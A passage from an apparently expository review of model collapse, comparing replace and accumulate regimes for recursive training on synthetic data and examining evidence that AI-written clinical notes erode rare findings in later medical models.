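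The chain also had no quality control, so every continuation went into the next training set, including nonsense. Even AlpaCare removed near-duplicates, and FineMedLM-o1 checked its responses. A model as small as OPT-125m also passes on many more mistakes than a current model would. Shumailov and colleagues expected the same effect in larger models trained from scratch, but did not test this because of the carbon emissions.

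The experiment also did not use instruction pairs. Its models continued encyclopedia text, a task that has no questions and does not define a correct response. A developer who chooses the questions can include some about a rare disease in every generation of training data, although the answers could still get worse.

Finally, the main measure was average perplexity, which depends mostly on common words. Shumailov and colleagues did not check whether the models retained particular rare facts, so the medical version of the tail-loss argument relies more on the mathematics than on their language-model results.

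### Larger models since 2024

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) is the closest repeat of the experiment with a modern model. The researchers turned wikitext2 into instruction data and repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is 64 times the size of OPT-125m, on its own output. When they generated the text at a high temperature, which makes word choice more random, perplexity on real text rose with every generation from the first to the fifth. Neither the larger model nor the instruction format was enough to prevent the model from getting worse. The outcome depended on the data-generation method as well as the number of rounds, since a smaller Llama model trained with the researchers' own method improved on every benchmark in the study for nine generations, though the gains gradually levelled off.

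Unfiltered training of a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, led to repetitive phrasing and fewer distinct word sequences over six generations in *No Model Required* (2026).

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) directly tested what happens to rare content. They ran ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using 50,000 passages per generation. Each generation restarted from the same base model, so any damage had to come through the data. In the Llama runs, they ranked 50 sentence constructions by frequency and measured how much of their entropy, a measure of variety, remained. The rarest quarter kept 32 per cent, and the most common quarter kept 88 per cent. Among the first to disappear were rhetorical questions and sentences that stress one detail, such as "It was the left kidney that failed". This is good evidence that larger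 models lose rare content first, although the study measured sentence constructions rather than diseases.

Testing only early generations could have missed the problem, because the Llama model's score on a test of handling new combinations of familiar sentence parts rose from 0.34 to 0.39 by generation 3 before falling to 0.21 by generation 10. Guo and colleagues found that filtering prevented this fall. They used a larger model to score each passage on tasks such as whether a reader could extract answers from it, then trained on the best 70 per cent. Keeping a random 70 per cent did not preserve the link between sentence structure and meaning, so the benefit came from selecting passages by score.

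The filter has to stay independent of the model it checks. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained several code-writing models on their own programs, selecting 5,000 each round. Every model ended below its starting score, whatever the filter. Fixed checks, such as whether a program compiles, kept the code runnable and sometimes reduced the decline. When a model judged its own programs, it could approve more of them even as fewer were correct. Medicine has few automatic checks as strict as a compiler, so self-review is tempting there and its failures are harder to notice.

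The study by Sumit and colleagues is the closest of these to medical question answering, and they found no general collapse. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but its confidence became less reliable. On the fifth of questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent. A medical model that changed in this way would get almost the same exam score as before, but more of the answers it was surest of would be wrong.

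## Keeping the real data: when collapse is avoided

Researchers disagree about whether model collapse is inevitable. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call it inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and warn that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, think it unlikely in practice because real data stays available and more keeps arriving. Both positions rest on experiments and proofs. Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about what happens to old data between training rounds, and some from different definitions of collapse.

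### Three ways to reuse data

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 real records, and each model it trains writes 1,000 more. Under the replace regime, the next model trains only on the latest 1,000, as in the main version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. Under accumulate, it trains on all the records so far. The tenth model then trains on 10,000 records, including all 1,000 real ones, though the real share falls with each model.

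Training on a growing dataset takes more and more compute, so Kazdan and colleagues also studied a fixed training budget. The dataset still grows as before, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size, such as 1,000 records.

A finding that appears in only one real record has about an 84 per cent chance of being lost for good within ten rounds of replacement. Under accumulation, that record is in every training set. With a fixed budget, the tenth model has only a 10 per cent chance of training on the record, although its training set may include synthetic copies. If one sample misses the finding, a later sample can still include it.

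### Language models trained on accumulated stories

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation in small language models of 9 million to 126 million parameters. They trained the first model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. It then wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data here was synthetic. For this comparison, it only matters that the original stories stayed the same.)

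The table shows perplexity on original stories held back for testing, converted from the losses that Gerstgrasser and colleagues report for their smallest model. At a low temperature, a model picks its most likely words more often.

| Sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, accumulate | Fourth model, replace | Tenth model, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18 |
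| 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |

The largest model followed the same pattern. By the fourth round, its perplexity had fallen from 5.5 to 4.9 under accumulation and risen from 5.5 to 9.3 under replacement.

The accumulating models also trained on more text, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grew to the same size as the accumulated one. The fourth model's perplexity was then 8.8, so the extra text helped, but less than keeping the original stories did.

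At least part of the slight improvement under accumulation probably came from longer training, so it doesn't show that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new. In a run on a fifth of the stories, accumulation cut the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from 2.56 to 2.28 by the fourth model. Training three times on the original stories alone cut it to 1.99.

### Why the error stays bounded

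Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Suppose a model predicts a blood test result from *d* measurements, such as age and weight. The real result is a weighted sum of the measurements, with true weights *w\**, plus random noise with variance σ². In each round, the latest model generates new results from the same *T* patients' measurements and adds fresh noise.

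Fitting the real data gives *w*₁ = *w\** + *e*₁, where *e*₁ is the error caused by noise in that batch. On average, it adds a squared prediction error of

V = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

With 10 measurements and 111 patients, for example, V is a tenth of the noise variance.

Under replacement, the second model learns from results generated with *w*₁, so its weights are *w*₁ plus a new error, *e*₂. After *n* rounds, the weights are

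wₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

The errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected squared error after *n* rounds is *n*V.

Under accumulation, fitting all the batches together gives the same weights as fitting each batch separately and averaging the results, because every batch uses the same measurements. The first *n* − 1 fits average to *wₙ₋₁*, the previous model. The fit to the newest batch is *wₙ₋₁* + *eₙ*, and it counts for only 1/*n* of the average:

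wₙ = ((n − 1)/n) wₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(wₙ₋₁ + eₙ) = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Each new error is therefore divided by the number of the round it came from:

wₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n.

Dividing an error by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the expected squared error is V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²). The sum in parentheses stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however large *n* is. The table gives this error in multiples of V and includes the version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grows each round.

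| Rounds | Replace | Replace with growing synthetic data | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The proof relies on the errors being random, so they partly cancel out. Suppose instead that every synthetic batch shifted the results in the same direction by an amount *b*. Under accumulation, the total shift after *n* rounds would be *b*(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which grows without limit. It would reach 1.9*b* after 10 rounds and 4.2*b* after 100, compared with 99*b* after 100 rounds under replacement. A model that consistently plays down a symptom is closer to this case than to random noise.

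Sampling can introduce a consistent error of this kind. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that low-temperature sampling eventually lets one output crowd out all others, and extends its results to chains that receive limited outside data each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no such decline when they accumulated low-temperature text, but they ran only a few rounds.

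Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, show that accumulation can prevent collapse in a much wider class of models than linear regression. Under standard statistical assumptions, a chain can avoid collapse even as the real share of its data falls towards zero. They also construct models that break some of these assumptions and collapse arbitrarily fast, even with the original data still in the training set.

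### Fine-tuning on real and synthetic instructions

Kazdan and colleagues tested accumulation in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. One was repeatedly fitting a normal distribution, as in the blood sodium example. With 100 values per round, accumulation leaves an average of 98.4 per cent of the original variance, no matter how many rounds are run. Ignoring drift in the mean, the probability of a sodium level of 128 or lower would fall only from about one in 740 to one in 800. Under replacement, the probability typically falls to one in 3.5 million after 100 rounds.

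The paper's language-model experiment is closer to medical instruction tuning. It used Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The real data was Nvidia's instruction-following dataset, HelpSteer2. Under replacement, each model trained on about 12,500 examples from the model before it. Under accumulation, the dataset grew by about that number each round. Measured by loss on real test examples over ten rounds, all three sizes collapsed under replacement but not under accumulation.

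In five settings, including instruction tuning, the fixed budget led to a higher loss than full accumulation but a lower loss than replacement, and the loss usually levelled off. This matters for developers who can store all their data but can't train on all of it every time.

In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tested how much real data a developer needs before synthetic data stops being useful. They tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on HelpSteer2, had it write 100,000 responses and kept the 55,000 that were short enough. They then mixed varying numbers of these responses with 128 to 12,000 real examples, tuned a model on each mixture and measured its loss on real data.

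With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones helped, and the best number to add was around 1,000. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and real data alone could beat a mixture containing ten times as many real examples. The number of real examples predicted the loss better than their percentage did, although both mattered, so a dataset described only as "20 per cent real" is hard to judge.

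Many medical projects have few enough real examples to benefit from added synthetic data. MedAlign, for instance, includes 303 clinician-written answers, and the results above suggest supplementing a set of that size with about 1,000 synthetic pairs rather than 50,000.

These numbers may overstate the benefit for a team that has only 128 real examples. The model that wrote the synthetic responses had apparently trained on the full HelpSteer2 dataset, so its responses could pass on information from thousands of real examples to a model given only 128 of them. A team without the full dataset would have a weaker generator.

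The experiment also tested self-training, since the generator and the student were the same small model. AlpaCare learned from much stronger models, which can supply medical knowledge that the student lacks. In distillation, it could take much more synthetic data to do harm, or the data might never become harmful if the generator is good. Kazdan and colleagues also filtered responses only by length, so a developer who removed wrong answers could probably use more synthetic data safely.

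### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much less reassuring conclusion. They prove that a fixed share of synthetic data, even 1 per cent, can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. For linear regression with many more examples than measurements, the error is roughly

σ²d/n + p²c².

Here *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share and *c*² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic answers differs from the real one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error can't fall below *p*²*c*².

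How much this matters depends on the share of synthetic data and the size of the dataset. Suppose *d* is 10 and σ² and *c*² are both 1. With 1 per cent synthetic data, the lowest possible error is 0.0001. Ordinary sampling error is larger than that until the dataset reaches 100,000 examples, so the limit hardly matters for smaller projects. With 10 per cent synthetic data, the lowest possible error is 0.01, and the limit matters from about 1,000 examples.

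Giving real examples more weight in training doesn't solve the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues show that, with enough real data, the best weight for flawed synthetic data approaches zero. This fits Kazdan and colleagues' finding that synthetic examples hurt once real ones were plentiful.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the proof. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on mixtures of original and generated children's stories. With moderate amounts of generated text, the model improved more slowly as training data was added. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but they argued this from the theory.

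These results are compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' accumulation proof because the two rest on different assumptions about the generator. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that its errors are random and shrink as each batch gets larger, while Dohmatob and colleagues assume that its answers stay wrong by the same amount, however much data there is. The second assumption better fits a medical model trained on text from a generator with a fixed misconception.

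The studies also measure different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps rising from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. In a chain, the error can level off instead of rising or falling. After 100 rounds of accumulation, for example, the regression error is 1.63V, whereas 100 batches of real data would have cut it to about V/100.

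The first real batch alone gives an error of V, which is lower than the error from the accumulated data. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for estimating an average when no real data arrives after the first round and every example counts equally. Accumulation limits the damage from recursive training, but it can't add information that the first batch didn't contain.

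### The value of knowing which records are real

To ignore synthetic data, a developer has to know which data is synthetic. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) calculates how much this knowledge helps in a theoretical setting where each round brings *n* new samples and a share α of them is real. A developer with source labels can pick out the *nα* real samples. Without labels, the whole batch is only as useful as about *nα*² real samples, even if the developer knows α.

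Suppose a hospital adds 10,000 notes, knows that 10 per cent are real and wants to estimate how common a finding is. If each note is labelled as real or synthetic, the hospital can count the finding in the 1,000 real notes. Otherwise, it must take the frequency in the whole batch, subtract the previous model's expected contribution and divide the remainder by 0.1. The division makes random error ten times larger and its variance 100 times larger, so the 10,000 notes give an estimate about as precise as 100 real notes would.

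If the real share stays above some fixed level, this penalty stays within a constant factor. If the share falls towards zero, the error without labels can become arbitrarily many times larger than the error with them. Both calculations concern the best possible method in the worst case, and Kanabar and Gastpar caution that their results don't apply directly to practical settings.

Ordinary training makes no such correction. Amin and colleagues studied a learner that averages a growing mixture of unlabelled real and synthetic data. If at least half of each round's data is real, the squared error falls about as fast as it would with real data alone. If 90 per cent is synthetic, the squared error after 100 rounds is about 78 per cent of its first-round value, compared with 1 per cent with real data alone.

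They found a worse problem in classification, even when the task is only to learn a cut-off on one scale, such as the blood pressure above which to treat. When more than half of the new labels come from earlier models, standard training can stop improving the model. Other algorithms can still learn the right cut-off if computing time is not a constraint.

*Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to watermarked samples, which carry a hidden signal that a model wrote them. A hospital could get the same information more simply by labeling model-drafted notes as they enter the system.

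### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues describe two research groups that drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, which showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. Alemohammad and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

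The table lists the eight meanings of "model collapse" that Schaeffer and colleagues identified and gives the evidence on each when the original data stays in the training set.

| Meaning of "collapse" | Evidence under accumulation |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Not seen in the language-model experiments |
| Average error rises at all | Happens in the regression proof, but not in the story models |
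| Average error grows without limit | Ruled out in the regression proof |
| Variety shrinks to nothing | Ruled out for normal distributions |
| More data helps less than it should | Happens when a fixed share of the data has lasting flaws |
| Whole categories vanish or blur together | Little direct evidence |
| Rare content disappears | Partly seen in generated images of faces |
| Invented content appears | Little direct evidence |

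*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines collapse as more data helping less. More precisely, it defines collapse as a change in scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. By this definition, accumulation can fail even when the average error barely changes. Both groups can therefore accept each other's equations.

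Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition of collapse. Researchers don't know how quickly the flaws in synthetic data will shrink as generators improve, or whether the real share of future training data will approach zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found no work linking definitions of collapse other than average error to whether developers replace or accumulate data. They expect average error to stay under control but rare content from real data to disappear, at an unknown rate. Schaeffer co-wrote both of the main accumulation studies, so this warning comes from a researcher on the generally optimistic side of the debate.

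### Why rare diseases can still disappear

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw signs of this loss when they trained image models on about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under accumulation, the faces a model generated on its own still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them. Similarly, a medical model might recognise a rare disease in a case a doctor describes, yet almost never generate such a case for the next model's training data.

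Average loss can hide this. In the smallest story model, accumulation improved the loss by about 0.08. The average would improve by the same amount if loss improved by 0.10 on 99 per cent of the text and worsened by 1.9 on the rarest 1 per cent, which would make perplexity on that rare text almost seven times as high. There is no evidence that this happened in the experiment, but the average loss would not show it if it had.

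King's College London announced in May, in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent total collapse "in all cases". The theoretical study, published in Physical Review Letters, concerns exponential families, a broad class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the normal distribution.

In the preprint *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) add the outside data point in every round, so a single real example at the start isn't enough. They are also more cautious than the announcement, and say that the benefit of outside data "depends on the details of the model". They have evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, but have not yet tested it in large networks.

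For example, without outside data, the share of records with a yes-or-no finding drifts at random until all of them have it or none do. If one randomly chosen real record is added each round, the share can't stay at either extreme, because a record of the missing kind will eventually turn up. A larger synthetic dataset dilutes the real record but slows the random drift to the same degree, so one real record per round can be enough however large the dataset is.

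Even if the chain never collapses in the formal sense, a rare disease can be missing from the training data for a very long time. Suppose that one real patient in 1,000 has the disease, and that each round combines 1,000 synthetic records with one real one. A real case then arrives about once every 1,000 rounds. By a rough calculation, copies of it last about 15 rounds on average before they disappear by chance, so the disease would be missing about 98 per cent of the time.

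Adding the same real case every round would not solve this, because in this simple model nothing would balance the repeated case and the disease would slowly spread to every record. To keep the disease reliably present at a realistic frequency, each round would need several real cases among an ordinary mix of other patients. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, that means several thousand new real records per round.

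## Retraining models on AI-written clinical records

A hospital that drafts notes with a language model and later trains a new model on those notes creates a chain like the one Shumailov and colleagues studied. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested such chains on clinical text. Within four rounds, rare findings disappeared from the generated records and many reports became identical. This is good evidence that unfiltered recursive training damages medical models, but weaker evidence about what will happen in hospitals, because the main experiments discarded the real notes after the first round, used mostly small models and trained on text that no clinician had corrected.

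### How the chains worked

The team fine-tuned a model on real records to make generation 0, which then wrote a synthetic dataset. Generation 1 trained only on that dataset and wrote the next one, and so on through generation 4. As in Guo and colleagues' experiment, every generation restarted from the original pretrained model.

| Task | Real data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports, written without an image | 216,307 reports | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
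| Mixed clinical notes | 790 notes | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| Glaucoma notes | 1,000 notes | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters |
| Discharge instructions | 9,464 training examples | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters |
| Chest X-ray reports, written from the image | 9,781 images with reports | R2GenGPT, built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 |

In the first three tasks, the model received no information about a patient. For the X-ray reports, the prompt was little more than the heading "Findings:". A rare finding could reach the next generation only if the model happened to write about it.

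### What disappeared from the notes

The X-ray reports written without an image lost nearly all their variety. Their vocabulary fell from 12,078 distinct words at the start to about 200 by generation 4, when 95 per cent of the reports followed a narrow template. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the team checked. The reports mostly mentioned pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart.

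Chance alone can't explain this loss, because even a finding mentioned once in 1,000 reports appears more than 200 times in a dataset this large. The sampling and training settings are a likelier cause. The model sampled at a temperature of 0.7, chose only among the most likely words and trained for up to ten passes over each dataset. Sumit and colleagues traced a similar narrowing to repeated passes and restricted sampling. Because He and colleagues report no run with a single pass and unrestricted sampling, it is unclear how much of the damage would remain with those settings.

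The mixed notes came from several specialties, including cardiology and emergency medicine. The table shows the number of distinct medical terms in each set of notes and the published perplexity figures for real notes.

| Notes | Distinct medical terms | Perplexity on real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 656 | 17 |
| Generation 1 | 464 | 81 |
| Generation 2 | 379 | 214 |
| Generation 3 | 303 | 440 |
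| Generation 4 | 222 | 787 |

The number of medical terms dropped at first partly because the synthetic sets were shorter than the real notes. The published ratios of distinct words to total words imply that the real notes contained about 447,000 words and each synthetic set only 260,000 to 290,000. The later decline is more convincing, because the number of terms halved between generations 1 and 4 while the amount of text grew slightly. Perplexity also kept rising, whereas in the Nature experiment it levelled off after one round.

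The glaucoma notes changed differently. The number of distinct words rose from 11,195 to 37,456 as Qwen filled the notes with irrelevant material. A penalty on repeated words may have contributed, since a similar penalty made the Nature chain worse. Terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5 per cent per 1,000 words, and terms for procedures fell by 62.9 per cent, partly because the irrelevant material diluted them. A developer who monitored only the number of distinct words would have thought the notes were becoming more varied.

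Writing discharge instructions is closer to real hospital use, because the model received each patient's actual diagnoses and medicines. Advice on medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs still fell from 7.89 to 1.18 mentions per 1,000 words, although the patient information should have brought rare conditions back in every round. By generation 3, stock phrases outnumbered this advice. The overlap between the patient information and the instructions fell by 99.1 per cent, probably because each generation learned from instructions that were less related to the patient and so learned to ignore the patient information.

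### Reports written from X-rays

R2GenGPT was trained on the same real X-rays in every generation, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. Its reports still converged, with the share that were distinct falling from 96.2 per cent at the start to 0.9 per cent by generation 4. Average detection of five serious findings fell from 80 to 8 per cent. The share of reports containing invented content stayed at about 20 per cent, so the decline came from leaving out real findings. The model generated its reports with beam search, which probably sped up the convergence.

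He and colleagues also measured false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for patients who had a serious one. It rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent, probably of all reports rather than of patients with a serious finding. By generation 4, about 95 per cent of reports described a normal X-ray, so well over 40 per cent of those patients must have received a normal report.

Several of the published figures conflict. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82 to 30 per cent. In another, the share of reports identifying it rises from 34.2 to 95.2 per cent, which the team attributes to invented findings. A counting error seems more likely, because the same share of reports, 95.2 per cent, was classed as normal. Normal reports often include a phrase such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", which a simple word search would count as a pneumothorax.

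The first analysis checked for negation only in the 30 characters before the finding. In the sentence "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", the word "No" starts 44 characters before "pneumothorax", so the check would miss the negation. This could explain why pneumothorax detection appeared to hold up better than the rest.

The text also gives a 70 per cent fall in an overall safety score, while a figure caption gives 55 per cent. The caption is right, since the score fell from 0.843 to 0.381. The score averages detection, freedom from invented content and usefulness, and the first two alone contribute 0.29, so it could not have fallen by 70 per cent, to 0.25. Finally, the share of normal reports at the start is 40.1 per cent in the text and 60 per cent in a caption. These add up to about 100, so one of them is probably the share of abnormal reports.

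He and colleagues first posted the paper in January 2026. A revised version with two more authors still contains all these conflicts. The conflicts don't undermine the main result, because counting distinct reports doesn't depend on searching for findings. But the abstract lists pneumothorax first among the findings that vanish, and the evidence that it vanishes is unreliable.

### Synthetic images and demographic drift

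The team also trained a chain of image generators, starting from 5,534 real chest X-rays. Image quality worsened with each generation, and pneumonia appeared in fewer of the images. In a separate test, adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones gave a diagnostic model no consistent benefit. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging*, Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 studies and found somewhat better results. Adding synthetic images to real ones improved classification accuracy by a median of 4.3 per cent, although training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones. They judged only 38 per cent of the studies to have a low risk of bias.

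In the image chain, the share of male patients rose from 53 to 70 per cent, and ages clustered around 60. With more than 5,000 images per generation, chance would typically change the male share by only about one percentage point over four rounds. Either the generator was biased towards men, or the method of judging a patient's sex became less reliable as the images got worse.

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured demographic drift in text, which He and colleagues did not. They worked outside medicine, retraining a small Qwen model on biographies it had written and measuring the gap between men and women in how accurately it identified a person's occupation. Over five rounds, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 17.9 when each round restarted from the same model, and to 19.4 when each round continued from the last. If medical text behaves similarly,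 a hospital that keeps updating one model could see more drift than in a chain with restarts, like the one He and colleagues used.

### The confidence gap

He and colleagues ran a smaller chain, with 5,000 X-ray reports per generation, to test possible remedies. When the chain used no real data after generation 0, the fourth-generation model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones. This means it typically gave the next word a probability of 93 per cent in its own text and 0.5 per cent in a radiologist's. The team calls the ratio between the two perplexities, here 196, the confidence gap.

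Restricted sampling probably explains part of the gap, but the match between a model and its own writing matters too. *ForTIFAI* (2025) compared a fine-tuned Llama model with its untuned base model. The fine-tuned model gave higher probabilities to text it had generated than to unseen text, while the base model gave both similar probabilities.

The gap could mislead a hospital that tests each new model on its latest notes. If AI drafted many of those notes, perplexity could improve while the model got worse at handling clinicians' writing. Proskurina and colleagues similarly saw perplexity on the training text fall as the gap between men and women grew. A fixed test set of notes written without AI would avoid this problem.

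"Confidence" is a slightly misleading name because perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, not diagnoses. A model may assign a high probability to "no acute findings" just because most of its training reports contain the phrase. He and colleagues link the gap to false reassurance, but they didn't test whether the models' certainty about particular diagnoses matched their accuracy.

### Real data, more data and filtering

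The team tried mixing in real reports, generating more synthetic ones, and filtering. The table shows the results at generation 4. (The starting perplexity follows from the published 39-fold increase. The starting vocabulary is 6,025 words in the text but 3,611 in a caption.)

| Training data in each round | Perplexity on real reports | Distinct words in generated reports |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0, for comparison | about 5.4 | 6,025 |
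| 5,000 synthetic reports | 211.5 | 62 |
| Synthetic reports, rising to 25,000 | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.2 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.8 | – |
| 75% real | 6.2 | – |

With 25 per cent real data, perplexity on real reports almost returned to its starting level, yet the generated reports used even fewer words than with no real data. Perplexity depends on all the probabilities a model assigns, including those for text it rarely writes. If a model writes a template report three times out of four and otherwise writes like a radiologist, its probability of producing any particular real report is a quarter of what it would be without the template. Spread over a 60-word report, that reduction raises perplexity by only about 2 per cent.

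The vocabulary count, by contrast, depends on which words remain after sampling. Suppose the template's next word has a probability of 75 per cent, and 50 words from real reports share the other 25 per cent equally. At a temperature of 0.7, the template word's probability rises to about 96 per cent. The model's top-p cut-off of 95 per cent then removes all 50 alternatives.

A model can therefore recognise real reports well without ever writing one like them. Twenty-five per cent real data might be enough for a model that only reads records, but not for one that drafts notes or generates the next training set. Less restrictive sampling might bring back some of the missing words, but He and colleagues did not test this.

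The share of real data had little effect on how well the model predicted its own reports. He and colleagues give two sets of figures for perplexity on this text, ranging across the three mixtures from 1.06 to 1.21 in one set and from 1.48 to 1.54 in the other. In both sets, the confidence gap narrows mainly because the model gets better at predicting real reports. The team calls the gap of 5.1 at 75 per cent real data close to "clinically acceptable", but no clinical outcome supports that threshold.

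Generating more synthetic reports slightly increased the number of distinct words but worsened perplexity on real reports. The extra volume may have sped up the damage, as He et al. conclude, but the larger datasets also meant up to five times as many training steps, which could have moved the model further from its starting point. The perplexities also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 209 around the mean of 211.5.

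The filter used GPT-2 Large, a separate model, to convert each report into a list of numbers representing its content and style. It kept the 75 per cent of synthetic reports that were closest to real ones, and favoured real reports that were unlike the others. This raised the vocabulary from 43 to 93 words, still under 2 per cent of the original 6,025. The abstract's claim that filtering with real data "effectively preserves diversity" is therefore too strong for text. It's unclear which half of the filter helped. Choosing unusual real reports probably protects rare findings, but removing unusual synthetic reports could discard some.

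At 25 per cent real data, each round included 1,250 real reports, but He and colleagues don't say how a model trained on those alone would have performed. Kazdan and colleagues found that adding synthetic examples usually made a model worse when it was trained on more than about 1,000 real ones, so leaving out the synthetic reports may have been the best remedy here.

### How close hospitals are to this loop

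AI-written text is already common in medical records. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.5 per cent of US hospitals used generative AI in clinical work in 2024 and another 24.7 per cent planned to adopt it soon. Many of the tools are scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note.

Clinicians often leave most of a draft unchanged. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Across the 960 notes with detailed editing data, physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. They left 14.9 per cent of the notes unedited.

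Those edits add information that a closed chain never receives. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* found that doctors deleted 5 per cent of the scribe's words but added about two words for every five it had written. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that editing was heaviest in the assessment and plan, where clinicians record their diagnostic reasoning and next steps. Each scribe note also starts from a new conversation with a real patient, so a rare disease can enter the record even if earlier notes never mentioned it.

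He and colleagues tested how much correction their generated text needed, but not how correcting it would affect the chain of models. Two physicians, who didn't know which model had written each summary, edited 100 discharge summaries until they considered them acceptable. On average, they changed 56.8 per cent of the characters in summaries from the model trained on real data. This rose to 65.4 per cent after one round of synthetic training and 87.6 per cent in the last two generations. The measures aren't directly comparable, but even the first model's summaries seem to have needed far more correction than the Davis scribe's text.

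The team argues that hurried clinicians would miss such errors because the text is fluent. That's plausible, but the editing study didn't test it, because the physicians had to correct every summary. They rewrote most of the worst ones. The edited summaries weren't used for retraining, so the study can't show whether normal clinical editing would slow the loss of rare findings.

There is also little evidence that AI-written hospital records are being used to train new models. He and colleagues state that AI-written content enters the training data of later medical models, but the three works they cite in support are from 2022 and 2023, before AI scribes were widespread. Most of their own experiments also use records that predate AI drafting, such as X-ray reports from 2011 to 2016. The risk will grow as developers replace these older collections with recent notes.

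AI-written notes can affect other models without any retraining. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had models summarise 300 hospital stays after adding AI-written text to the records. Another model rated the accuracy of these summaries on a five-point scale. Ratings were about 0.45 points lower when AI summaries made up half of a record than when the same amount of copied or standard text did. Rewording human notes with AI did not detectably change how similar the models' summaries were to the clinicians' own, so the content of the AI summaries seems to have caused the lower ratings.

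In a second test, Liu and colleagues added an unsupported diagnosis to each record as a possibility. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6 per cent of cases when it often occurs with the patient's main condition and 16.1 per cent when it rarely does. The model almost always still described the diagnosis as a possibility, but a clinician judged that several of the repeated diagnoses could lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care. Standard quality scores did not detect the problem. AI drafting can therefore add false content to a future training set as well as remove rare content from it.

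### Tags, minimum shares and sign-off

He and colleagues propose requiring hospitals to permanently tag AI-written content, developers to include a minimum share of verified human-written data when retraining, and clinicians to sign off on any AI-written document meant for patients.

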